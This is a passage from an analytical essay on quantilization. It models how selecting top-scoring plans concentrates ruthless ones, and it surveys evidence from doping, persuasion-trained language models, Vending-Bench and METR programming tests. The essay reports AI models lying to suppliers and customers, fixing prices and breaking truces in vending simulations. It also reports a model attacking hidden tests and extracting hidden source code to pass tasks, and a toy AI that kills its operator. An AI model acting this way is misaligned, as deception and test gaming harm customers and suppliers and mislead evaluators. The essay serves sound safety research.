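The exponent a describes how concentrated ruthless plans are in the top ranks, but not why. One simple explanation is that ruthless plans tend to score higher. Blackmail can win a retail chain that no discount would, and the forecast includes that gain but not the crime. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar split among the options open to an AI system that learns what people value. A typical action doesn't interfere with people or the reward, but options with extremely high scores tend to fall in a separate cluster of outliers that manipulate the people or tamper with the reward.

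A commenter on *When to use quantilization* describes the same structure among teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test results. Good teachers get better results on average, with some random variation. Any teacher can also raise results by teaching to the test, which leaves the pupils worse taught. If a head teacher ranks the staff by results alone, teaching to the test will be more common at the top of the list than among the staff as a whole.

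Suppose the scores of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of ruthless plans follow the same distribution shifted up by 1, 2 or 3. As before, one plan in a thousand is ruthless.

For a shift of 2, the ruthless share is 1% when the cut is at a score of about 1.48. About 691 of the 9,990 ordinary plans (6.9%) score higher than that, as do about seven of the ten ruthless plans (70%). Together, these 698 plans are 7.0% of the pool, so q* is 7.0%. The same calculation for the other shifts gives the following.

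| Ruthless plans score higher by | d(q) for the top 1,000 | d(q) for the top 100 | d(q) for the top 10 | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.92% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 3.7% | 13% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 0.96% | 7.4% | 40% | 9.5% |

The smallest safe quantile, q*, rises about twelvefold from the first row to the last, while the number of ruthless plans in the pool stays at ten. Most of the increase comes between a shift of 1 and a shift of 2. After that q* can rise only a little more, because most of the ruthless plans are already above the cut. The top q* of the pool contains about 8% of the ruthless plans with a shift of 1, 70% with a shift of 2 and 95% with a shift of 3. Multiplying these shares by 10% gives the last column.

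Ruthless plans are concentrated in the top ranks because, far above the average, the bell curve for ordinary plans falls off faster than the one for ruthless plans. With a shift of 2, each point of score multiplies the odds that a plan is ruthless by about 7.4. A plan with a score of 1 has a 0.1% chance of being ruthless, the same as a plan drawn at random. The chance rises to 0.7% at a score of 2, 5% at 3 and 29% at 4. The multiplier is about 2.7 for a shift of 1 and 20 for a shift of 3.

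A shift of about 2.6 closely reproduces the concentrated pool. It puts 9.1 ruthless plans in the top 1,000 on average, 6.0 in the top 100 and 2.8 in the top 10, and gives a q* of 8.9%. The running example is therefore roughly what a firm would see if a typical ruthless plan scored as well as the best 0.5% of ordinary ones, and it doesn't require an unusual arrangement of ranks.

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, though, and the results depend on it most at the very top. If the scores of ordinary plans had a heavier tail, more legitimate plans would reach the highest ranks and the ruthless share there would be lower. A given shift is less dangerous for a firm in an industry where an honest new product occasionally wins half the market than for one where honest plans gain a point or two of market share at most.

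### Ruthless plans that vary more

Ruthless plans can be concentrated in the top ranks even if they are no better on average. Suppose their scores have the same mean as those of ordinary plans but twice the standard deviation. Blackmailing the purchasing manager might win a whole retail chain's business, or the manager might go to the police and every chain might drop the firm. If the forecast counts the lost contracts, some ruthless plans score very well and others very badly.

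The ruthless share is now 1% at a cut of about 2.22. 1.3% of ordinary plans score above that cut, compared with 13% of ruthless ones. That is about 134 plans in total, so q* is 1.3%. The half of the ruthless plans that score badly have no effect on the top ranks.

In this model, if ruthless and ordinary plans have the same average score, half of the ruthless plans score below that average. Fewer than half can then be above a cut near the top, so q* is less than half of p/ε and can't rise above 5%, however widely the ruthless plans vary. When their standard deviation is three times that of ordinary plans, q* is 2.6%. A higher average and a wider spread reinforce each other. If ruthless plans score 1 point higher on average and have twice the spread, q* is 3.4%, compared with 0.8% for the shift alone and 1.3% for the spread alone.

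Greater variance concentrates ruthless plans nearer the top than a higher average does. With twice the spread, 0.26% of the top 1,000 plans are ruthless, compared with 0.39% with a shift of 1. In the top 10, the shares are 6.0% and 1.8%. A firm that compared the two pools at q = 10% would judge the pool with the wider spread safer, but at q = 0.1% that pool would be more than three times as likely to produce a ruthless plan.

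The extra variation can come from the forecast as well as from the plans themselves. A forecasting model trained on thousands of price cuts and very few blackmail campaigns may be much less accurate about blackmail. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies this effect in hiring and college admissions. In its model, two groups of candidates have the same distribution of true quality, and the selector's estimates are unbiased for both but noisier for one. A selector who takes the candidates with the highest estimates selects the noisier group at a higher rate when taking fewer than half of all candidates, and at a lower rate when taking more than half. A quantilizer with a small q selects from far fewer than half of the plans, so the first case applies.

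With noise of this kind, the highest-ranked ruthless plans are worse than they look, even by the firm's own measure. Suppose the true gains of all plans have a standard deviation of 1, the forecast is exact for ordinary plans, and its errors on ruthless plans are large enough to double the spread of their scores. An ordinary plan that scores 3 then has a true gain of 3, but a ruthless plan with the same score has an expected gain of only 0.75, because three quarters of the variance in ruthless scores is error. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, in their model, a selector who takes both groups at equal rates always gets better candidates on average than one who ignores the groups. For the firm, equal rates would mean limiting ruthless plans to 0.1% of the top, which would increase both safety and the true gain in market share.

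Research on people and organisations has found the same danger in extreme results. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that an exceptional result may be better evidence of how unpredictable the performance was than of the performer's ability. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, show that continued selection can be self-defeating. In their model, performance is skill plus noise, and skill is unrelated to risk-taking. The survivors' average skill may rise at first and later fall.

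How the firm should respond depends on which explanation is correct. If ruthless plans are better at gaining market share, their high forecasts are correct, and a more accurate forecast will not push them down the ranking. If they are only harder to predict, a more accurate forecast will remove some of them from the top ranks.

### When concentration grows and the overall share does not

The overall share p depends only on the base distribution. Concentration also depends on the score, so it can change even when the plans don't. Suppose ruthless plans gain 1 percentage point more market share than ordinary plans on average, and the forecasts in each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, most of it error. The shift is then 1 standard deviation, and q* is 0.8%. If the firm buys a better forecasting model that halves the standard deviation in both groups, the same 1-point advantage becomes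 a shift of 2 standard deviations, and q* rises to 7.0%. A quantilizer that still picks from the top 0.8% would then be much more dangerous, even though the forecasts have improved.

Reviewers who read a random sample of plans before and after the change would find about one ruthless plan in a thousand both times. They would learn little more by testing the quantilizer at a mild setting such as q = 50%, where even the worst possible ranking makes only 0.2% of the top half ruthless, compared with 0.1% if ruthlessness and score are unrelated. But with a shift of 3, narrowing the selection from the top 1,000 plans to the top 10 raises the ruthless share from just under 1% to 40%.

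Taylor's guarantee still holds. Concentration can raise the true risk toward the bound but not past it, so a firm that sets q at p/ε can exceed its tolerance only if p rises. In the discussion of the teachers, one reply points out that nothing guarantees a limit on how much the staff will exploit the test once their pay depends on it. Similarly, employees who learn which plans the system tends to choose may start to propose more ruthless ones, and the firm would then have to measure p again.

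A firm that sets q below p/ε is relying on the slack, so underestimating the concentration raises its chance of a ruthless choice much more than it would at a larger q. Suppose the firm believes the shift is 1 and sets q at 1%, expecting a 0.9% chance of a ruthless choice. If the shift is really 3, the chance is 7.4%. At q = 10%, the same mistake would raise the chance from 0.4% to just under 1%, still within the tolerance.

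## Allowing for long tasks and repeated choices

The quantiles calculated so far keep the chance of a ruthless plan within tolerance for a single choice. But a firm that buys such a system will use it many times, and each plan may have dozens of steps. The total risk rises steadily with the number of uses, and it can multiply with each step added to a plan.

### Ten choices instead of one

If each choice has a chance d of being ruthless and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one ruthless plan in m choices is

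1 − (1 − d)^m,

which is never more than md. At q = 10%, the firm's worst-case chance is 1% per choice. It reaches 50% after 69 choices, and a firm that asks for a new plan on each of 250 working days has a 92% chance of carrying out at least one ruthless plan.

To keep the whole series within the tolerance ε, the operators can allow each choice a chance of ε/m. This is safe even if the choices are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. With ε/m in place of ε, the worst-case bound gives

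q* = m × p/ε.

For ten choices, the firm's tolerance per choice falls to 0.1% and q* rises from 10% to 100%. (The exact formula for independent choices gives 99.5%.) The system can then only imitate people, and with an eleventh choice even imitation exceeds the tolerance.

Knowing how the ruthless plans rank helps less as the number of choices grows. The table compares the bound with the concentrated pool, which has nine of its ten ruthless plans in the top 1,000, and with the model in which ruthless plans score one standard deviation higher than ordinary ones.

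| Choices, m | Tolerance per choice | q* from the bound | q* in the concentrated pool | q* with a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 20% | 18% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A second choice raises q* about sevenfold in the last column. As expected from the exponent formula, a stricter tolerance reduces selection the most when concentration is mild.

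The firm could instead draw one plan and use it in ten regions. That is a single choice, so at q = 10% the chance of a ruthless plan stays at 1%. But if the plan is ruthless, the firm carries it out ten times, so the expected damage is the same as with ten separate choices.

Managers can also repeat the choice without realizing it. Suppose they find most of the system's plans dull and keep asking for another until they get an interesting one. If all ten ruthless plans are in the top 1,000 and the managers would reject 900 of the others, the final choice comes from 100 plans, ten of them ruthless. Although q is still 10%, the chance of a ruthless plan has risen from 1% to 10%, as high as it would be at q = 1%. The risk depends on the share of ruthless plans among those the managers would accept.

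### Harm that no single choice contains

Dividing the tolerance by m works when each ruthless plan causes harm on its own. MIRI notes that Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One possible cause is that the increases in probability multiply across choices. A quantilizer makes any single action up to 1/q times as likely as it is among people, so it can make a particular sequence of m actions up to (1/q)^m times as likely.

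Suppose the firm decides, in three separate choices, to hire the rival's systems administrator, buy the company that hosts the rival's order system, and schedule that system's maintenance for the week before the holidays. Each step is lawful and a board might approve it, so reviewers who check each choice for ruthlessness find nothing wrong, but together the steps shut the rival down. If people take each step 1% of the time, independently, the combination occurs once in a million. A quantilizer with q = 10% may take each step 10% of the time, which makes the combination a thousand times as likely.

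If the system ranks complete three-step plans and picks once from the top 10%, it can make the combination at most ten times as likely. Choosing whole plans therefore protects better against harms that build up over several steps. However, it also makes the plans longer, which creates a separate danger.

### The brick tower

A simple game shows the danger. An AI system has N steps to build a tower of N bricks while a human operator is present. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing with probability almost 1/2. With a tiny probability, p_step, it kills the operator and places a normal brick. The clumsy operator will knock the tower over if the system places a wobbly brick while he is alive, but once he is dead, wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones.

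Now pick at random among the runs that end with a complete tower. This is quantilization with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, where q is the share of runs that succeed. The chance of building the tower without killing anyone is (1/4)^N, because every brick has to be normal. The chance of building it with the killing at step k is about

(1/4)^(k−1) × p_step × (1/2)^(N−k),

since only normal bricks work before the killing and either kind works afterwards. Dividing this by (1/4)^N gives 4 × p_step × 2^(N−k). Adding up over all values of k gives the odds that a successful run includes a killing:

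4 × p_step × (2^N − 1), or about 4 × p_step × 2^N.

With p_step at 10^−20, about one in 22,000 successful 50-step runs includes a killing. The chance rises to 60% at 65 steps and 99.9% at 75. Longer tasks can therefore cause the same sudden failure that *Embedded Agency* warns harder selection can cause. An engineer who tested the system on towers of 50 bricks would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

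Each additional step doubles the odds, so p_step has to halve to compensate. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, p_step would have to be around 2^−1000, a decimal with about 300 zeros before its first nonzero digit. Testing could not confirm a probability that low.

The result changes completely if the operator is not clumsy. Wobbly bricks then work from the start, and killing him is just one more way to place a brick. The odds of killing him are about 2 × p_step × N while they are small, and they become even only after about 3.5 × 10^19 steps.

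The difference between the two versions is whether the harmful step multiplies the later ways to succeed. Let s be the chance that an ordinary step succeeds, and let k now stand for the factor by which the harmful step raises that chance for every later step. The odds of harm among successful runs are then about

(p_step/s) × (k^N − 1)/(k − 1).

In the tower, s is 1/4 and k is 2. Even if k were only 1.01, a 1% advantage per step, harm would become more likely than not after about 4,000 steps. The growth is still exponential under several changes to the rules, such as letting the system kill only at the first step or having the operator knock over an unsound tower only some of the time.

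### A ruthless step that wins every later step

Suppose the firm needs to win over a series of retail chains, one after another, and its campaign succeeds only if it wins them all. An honest offer has a 50% chance of winning each chain. At each step there is also a 0.01% chance that the plan turns ruthless and wins the chain that way. Over ten steps, the overall ruthless share is 0.1%, as before.

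In one version, the firm wins over a single chain with a forged laboratory result. In the other, it blackmails the head of the retailers' association, who then brings in every remaining chain.

| Chains to win | Ruthless share of all plans | Ruthless share of successful plans, if the step wins one chain | Ruthless share of successful plans, if it wins all later chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
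| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 15 | 0.15% | 0.3% | 87% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.5% |

With ten chains and the blackmail, about 12 of 10,000 plans succeed, and two of those are ruthless. Taylor's guarantee still holds, but picking only among successful plans means setting q at about 0.12%, far below the 10% minimum that the bound requires for a single choice. At q = 10%, the firm would stay within its tolerance but pick a plan that wins all ten chains only about one time in 85. The danger comes from insisting on success at a task that almost no plan in the base achieves. The tower is a more extreme case, because at 65 steps only about two runs in 10^39 succeed.

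Long plans also tend to involve delegation. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the new agents it builds quantilizers too. A firm's two-year campaign might include pricing software that maximizes revenue, and quantilizing the choice of campaign does not limit how hard that software optimizes afterwards. If people routinely include such software in their plans, it will not be rare in the base distribution.

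### What Turner and Tadepalli proved about quantilizers

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a more general reason to expect selection to favour plans that gain power. In their introductory example, a ghost kills the video game character Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A fruit has the highest value in four of them, so a maximizer stays alive in twice as many cases as it dies.

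The theorem extends this count to larger sets of outcomes. Suppose one set contains n copies of another, which means roughly that it is n times as large and has the same structure. For any assignment of values to outcomes, at least n times as many reshufflings of those values favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Staying alive or gaining power usually keeps more outcomes within reach, so most reshufflings favour it. Turner and Tadepalli prove the theorem for maximizers, minimizers, best-of-n with uniform draws, and quantilizers at every q. Turner adds in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

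For quantilizers, though, the proof requires a uniform base distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. Such a base favours power even before any selection. With no selection (q = 1), a uniform draw from Pac-Man's three outcomes lands on a fruit two times in three. Human plans are far from uniformly distributed, because people seldom try to seize control.

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result holds for some other bases, but only where every outcome in the larger set is at least as likely as any outcome in the smaller one. If the larger set consists of outcomes that people reach by seizing control, and these are rarer than ordinary outcomes, the condition fails, and the firm would learn little about its own pool from a proof of the conjecture. The brick tower is more relevant because its base is heavily weighted against killing, yet killings still come to make up almost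 all the successful runs.

The theorem also counts reshufflings of values, whereas the firm has one particular score. Most reshuffled scores would be absurd as business goals, and the count does not show whether a forecast of market share is among the scores that favour seizing control. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems. One of his two main cases is an earlier model by Turner and colleagues.

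### How human plans differ from random steps

The tower game leaves out human oversight, the form of the system's goals and any bias in how it picks among plans, among other things, so its step counts are not forecasts for any real system. If the base consists of human plans, the most important simplification is that each step is an independent random draw, whereas a person building a tower looks at the bricks and remembers what the last one did.

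People therefore succeed far more often than random steps do, which limits how much harm can grow. By the bound, picking only successful plans multiplies the ruthless share by at most one over the success rate. If 30% of human plans for a task succeed, the firm's ruthless share can rise from 0.1% to at most 0.33%, however many steps the plans have. The ruthless share can grow exponentially with plan length only if the success rate falls exponentially. The success rate doesn't fall that fast for many long tasks, but it may for the ones people almost never complete, and those are the tasks for which a firm would most want a more capable system.

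A person's choices also tend to be consistent. Someone who refuses to blackmail the first retailer will probably refuse to blackmail the tenth. Suppose the firm replaces its ten separate choices with one ten-part plan, written by one person. If each part has a 0.1% chance of being ruthless, independently of the rest, about 1% of such plans contain a ruthless part and q* is still about 100%. If instead one planner in a thousand is ruthless in every part and the others never are, the share of plans with a ruthless part stays at 0.1% and q* is 10%. The firm can find out which case is closer to the truth by having reviewers read complete plans.

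### Retaliation, law and lost trust

Ruthless plans carry risks that honest plans avoid. A blackmailed manager may go to the police, a rival may retaliate, and retailers may stop dealing with a firm they no longer trust. A longer plan leaves more time for these reactions, so length can also lower the ranking of ruthless plans.

Suppose that after a ruthless step, each later step carries a chance h that someone exposes the ruthless step and the campaign collapses. The factor k then becomes k × (1 − h). In the firm's ten-chain campaign, where k is 2, the blackmail's effect depends on h as follows.

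| Chance of exposure per later step, h | Ruthless share of successful plans |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 25% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 75% | 0.04% |

Exponential growth stops once h reaches 1 − 1/k, which is 50% here. When h is 75%, successful plans are ruthless less often than plans in general. About half of the ruthless plans that still succeed take their ruthless step at the last chain, too late to be exposed. Reviewers who rely mainly on sanctions should therefore check the ends of plans most closely.

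Sanctions lower a plan's rank only if the score includes them. If the firm's forecast stops after one year, a prosecution in the third year does not lower the score. The firm also has to estimate h correctly from the few blackmail campaigns in its data.

A ruthless plan may also remove the people who would impose the sanction. In the tower, the system kills the only person who could object, so h is zero from then on. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as power, and concludes that the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A firm that faces competitors, courts and newspapers has no such chance, and h will be well above zero for most of its ruthless plans. This is more doubtful when the firm blackmails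 the head of the retailers' association, who is best placed to expose the scheme but now has a reason to keep it secret.

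## Checking whether successful plans are in fact more ruthless

Ruthless plans rise in the ranking when their advantages outweigh the risk of exposure, but we can't tell from theory alone how often that happens. Some evidence comes from sport, where a doped result counts the same as an honest one until a laboratory detects the doping. More recent evidence comes from AI systems that write sales pitches, run simulated businesses and solve programming tasks.

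### What a study has to measure

Researchers need to measure d(q)/p, the share of top plans that are ruthless divided by the share of all plans that are ruthless. To do so, they have to rank many attempts at the same task, including failures, and find out which were ruthless. A survey showing that many chief executives are manipulative would not be enough, because ordinary managers might be just as manipulative.

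The ratio depends on how narrow the top group is. The earlier bound limits it to 1/q, and it also can't exceed 1/p, because the ruthless share of the top group can't exceed 100%. In the firm's pool, where one plan in a thousand is ruthless, the ratio for the top 1% could be as high as 100. If one plan in five were ruthless, it could be at most 5. So a low ratio in a pool where cheating is common doesn't show that rare cheating would be evenly spread between the top plans and the rest.

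The hardest part is detecting the cheating. Investigators who look more closely at winners will find more cheating among them, even if everyone cheats at the same rate. If winners hide their cheating better, investigators will find too little of it. Missing the same fraction of cheats at every rank does less damage, because it lowers both shares by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged.

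### Doping in weightlifting

Doping closely resembles a ruthless plan. The rules forbid it, the athlete has to deceive the officials, and the score doesn't penalize it unless the athlete tests positive.

Ryoo, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Importance of weightlifting performance analysis in anti-doping*, collected 27,029 men's results from international competitions between 1998 and 2020. Of these, 289 (1.07%) belonged to lifters with a doping sanction. The researchers ranked the results within each body-weight category by total weight lifted and counted the sanctioned cases in each band of the ranking. Their counts imply the following ratios.

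| Group | Sanctioned results | Share of the group | Ratio to the overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17 | 6.3% | 5.9 |
| Top 5% | 72 | 5.3% | 5.0 |
| Top 10% | 116 | 4.3% | 4.0 |
| Top 25% | 191 | 2.8% | 2.6 |
| Top 50% | 250 | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| All | 289 | 1.07% | 1 |

The share of results that are sanctioned rises all the way up the ranking, from 0.15% in the bottom tenth to 6.3% in the top 1%. Ryoo and colleagues emphasize that the largest group of sanctioned cases, 75 of them, ranked between the top 10% and the top 25%, but that band contains fifteen times as many results as the top 1%, and fewer than 2% of its results are sanctioned.

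When they rank the same results within age groups instead, the ratio is only 2.1 for the top 1% and 3.1 for the top 10%. Heavier men lift more, so this ranking partly sorts lifters by body weight, and a doped lightweight can rank below an honest heavyweight. Ranking within weight categories removes that irrelevant variation and moves cheats further up, as the firm's better forecasting model did.

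In the earlier model, where ruthless plans score one standard deviation higher than ordinary ones, the ratio was 3.9 for the top 10% and 9.2 for the top 1%. Weightlifting is close to the first figure and below the second. If the firm's ruthless plans were as concentrated as the sanctioned lifters, its top 100 plans would contain 0.6 ruthless ones on average instead of six, and q = 1% would be within the firm's tolerance of 1%.

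Testing practice could account for much of the pattern. Ryoo and colleagues point out that most doping tests are of famous or highly ranked athletes. If officials tested lifters in the top 1% about six times as often as the average lifter, the ratio of 5.9 could appear even if doping were equally common at every rank. Other errors lower the ratio, because the unsanctioned group includes dopers who weren't caught and a sanctioned lifter's earlier results count as clean.

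The International Olympic Committee keeps athletes' samples for ten years, so laboratories can retest them with newer methods that detect steroids an athlete stopped taking long before the competition. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* (Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) reports that 515 weightlifters competed at the 2008 and 2012 Olympic Games, and that retests exposed 61 of them as dopers, including 34 medallists. In one men's class at the 2012 Games, all three medallists had doped.

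Each of these Games had 15 weight classes, so there were 90 medals. About 38% of the medallists had doped, compared with 12% of all competitors and 6% of those who won nothing. Doping was therefore 3.2 times as common among medallists as among all competitors. Medallists made up about 17% of competitors, so the highest possible ratio was 5.7. Someone relying on the laboratory methods of the time would have counted all 61 dopers as clean.

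However, the retests were targeted and may have focused on medallists. Weightlifting is also probably an extreme case, because it had the most medallists among those caught by retesting. But according to *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping policies*, 73 doping cases from the 2012 Games were found across eight sports, and athletes lost 31 medals as a result.

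### What athletes admit in surveys

Anonymous surveys avoid the bias towards testing winners, but they depend on honest answers. In *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024) invited 2,616 American athletes to say which banned substances and methods they had used in the past year without medical permission. Of the 1,398 whose answers they kept, 9.2% reported using at least one.

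The share hardly varied with the level of competition. It was 8.7% among Olympic and Paralympic athletes, 9.8% among those whose highest level was a world championship, and 9.2% among the rest. The ratio for the Olympic group is about 0.95, which suggests no concentration.

This is the best evidence against concentration in sport, but it has two weaknesses. First, the comparison by level counts all violations together, and the most common was using cannabis during competition, which 4.2% reported. Athletes use cannabis largely for recreation, recovery and sleep, so it is a poor stand-in for a ruthless plan. Only 2.9% reported anything from the categories that athletes use mainly to dope. Second, the survey covered only athletes good enough to be in the national testing programme, so it compares the best with the very good, whereas the firm wants to compare its best plans with the whole pool.

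Researchers can make honest answers safer by adding randomness. In one method, an athlete privately uses a die or a birthday to decide whether to answer the doping question or a harmless one. The researchers know how often each question comes up, so they can estimate how many athletes have doped without knowing which ones. In another method, the athlete reports only how many of five statements are true. Four are about birthdays, each with a 50% chance of being true, and the fifth is about doping. The average count would be 2 if no one had doped, so an average of 2.2 implies that 20% have.

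The two methods can give very different answers. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, compare them at two events in 2011.

| Event | Random choice of question | Count of true statements |
|---|---|---|
| World Championships in Athletics | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| Pan-Arab Games | 57.1% | 10.6% |

The World Championships presumably had the stronger field. By the first method, doping was about 20% less common there than at the Pan-Arab Games. By the second, it was twice as common, but that method's margins of error are wide enough to allow for no difference. Petróczi and colleagues estimate that about 32% of the athletes who counted statements at the World Championships did not follow the instructions.

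A comparison with less successful athletes has the same problem. An indirect survey of about 3,000 triathletes, cited in *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models*, estimated that 13.0% doped over a year. The World Championships figure is 1.6 or 3.4 times as high, depending on the method, but the two groups differ in sport as well as level. Drug tests don't settle the matter. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that only 0.5% and 3.6% of tests at the same two events in 2011 were positive, far below both survey estimates.

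Uncertainty about the doping rate also limits what the ratios can show. If 21% of athletes dope, the ratio can't exceed 4.7 even if every champion does.

### Manipulative people and ruthless plans

Research on careers concerns people instead of individual attempts. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* argues that agreeableness, the tendency to be trusting and considerate, could either help or hinder advancement. Agreeable employees get along with colleagues and may suit leadership positions that depend on cooperation. But they may also be too soft-hearted to compete for promotion, or may give up their own advancement to please others.

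Psychopathic traits, such as a lack of empathy and remorse, might help a manager's career while harming everyone else. *Examining the mechanisms linking Dark Triad traits to OCB* cites research finding that people with these traits sometimes rise quickly, although their employees often perform worse. A company that promotes managers for their apparent success then repeats the mistake in the firm's forecast.

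Dishonesty might also be common among powerful people because power makes people dishonest, in which case it may not have helped them gain power. *Cheating at the Top* finds that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does. This question of timing doesn't arise for a quantilizer, because a plan's ruthlessness is fixed before the system scores it.

Even if we knew reliably how much more common manipulative people are among successful people, we could not assume that ruthless plans are more common by the same factor. Suppose that 5% of all managers and 10% of directors are manipulative, and that one in 100 of a manipulative person's plans is ruthless, compared with one in 2,000 of anyone else's. Ruthless plans then make up 0.10% of all managers' plans and 0.15% of directors' plans. They are only about 1.5 times as common among directors' plans, although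 manipulative people are twice as common among directors.

A ratio for people can also be far lower than the ratio for plans. A manipulative manager might write mostly ordinary plans that score no better than anyone else's, plus an occasional ruthless one that scores among the best. Such managers might gain little in their careers but still write many of the best-scoring plans. A finding that manipulative people do no better at work would therefore not show that a small q is safe.

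### Language models trained on winning messages

Persuasion is closer to the firm's problem, because researchers can label each message separately. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes experiments in which two small language models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news stories. The models were told to stay truthful.

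For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers with different biographies chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. A separate model then checked new messages for false claims and other harmful content. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by facts such as age, education and income.

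In the main experiment, the best trained model won 57.5% of its contests against its untrained version. The next table shows the rate of harmful content after training divided by the rate before it, calculated from the average change across both models and both training methods.

| Harmful content | Readers with biographies | Readers with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 1.29 | 1.18 |
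| Populist rhetoric in elections | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Disinformation in elections | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.71 | 1.09 |

Misrepresentation and populism rose with both audiences, but the other increases mostly disappeared with the second. The results also differed between models, which the averages don't show. In the main experiment, when El and Zou used the readers' comments in training, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts by Alibaba's Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% of posts by Meta's Llama. Both models became more popular with readers.

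The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches, which is only about one extra misleading pitch in 800.

Small increases are still not reassuring, because choosing one of two drafts is very mild selection, which can at most double the share of any kind of message. If the ratio of 1.29 for sales held for the top 50% and grew according to the earlier exponent formula, it would exceed 5 for the top 1%. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, as the concentrated pool showed, so only an experiment with stronger selection could confirm the figure.

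Training can also increase disinformation by more than selection alone could. Picking the better of two drafts can at most double it, but disinformation in Qwen's posts rose 2.4-fold under one training method and 2.9-fold under the other. Unless the training articles happened to prompt more disinformation than the test articles, the model apparently learned a general tendency from the winning drafts instead of just reproducing them. A quantilizer with a fixed base can't learn in this way.

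El and Zou compare whole models before and after training. Checking the winning and losing drafts separately would measure the concentration more directly and exclude the effects of training. El and Zou also tested one trained model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred them to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But they acknowledge that real users may know more than simulated ones and may penalize invented claims. If so, ruthless messages would rank lower with real customers than in the simulation.

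### How the richest vending businesses earned their money

Running a business is the task most like the firm's. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model's only goal is to end with as much money as possible.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports one comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591. The business magazine Inc. quotes Andon Labs' list of Claude's tactics, which included price collusion, lying to suppliers and lying to customers about refunds.

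It is less clear how much these tactics earned. Claude World, an unofficial site, reports that the model credited refusing refunds with saving hundreds of dollars, well short of its $2,539 lead over Gemini 3. The model may have gained more by lying to a supplier. It claimed to buy exclusively from that supplier and got a 40% price cut.

Two later models from Anthropic make the connection between ruthlessness and profit less clear. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaves better than its predecessors and earns less, which fits the idea that ruthlessness increases profit. But Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, despite its ruthless behavior. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it lied to a supplier about a competing quote, planned to make a competitor dependent on it,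 and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

The winner was again ruthless in a simulated vending competition in the summer of 2026. Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the three could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Across all runs, it broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. It also invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

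With three competitors, the most ruthless one would also be the richest a third of the time by chance, so the apparently strong concentration could be a coincidence. The models also differ in skill, and a more capable model may earn more for reasons unrelated to its lies. A better test would run one model many times and compare the lies in its most profitable runs with those in all its runs. The public leaderboard has too few runs for this test, since each model's score is an average of only five, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation.

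Epoch AI also reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. Claude Opus 4.6 earned about an eighth of that. Because better honest management could add so much profit, the most profitable human plans might depend little on lying, even if the most profitable AI runs depend on it heavily.

### Cheating among successes on long programming tasks

In programming tests, AI models sometimes pass by exploiting the test instead of solving the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found so much of this in GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's ability. In one task, the model attacked hidden tests to find out what they contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the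 same setup.

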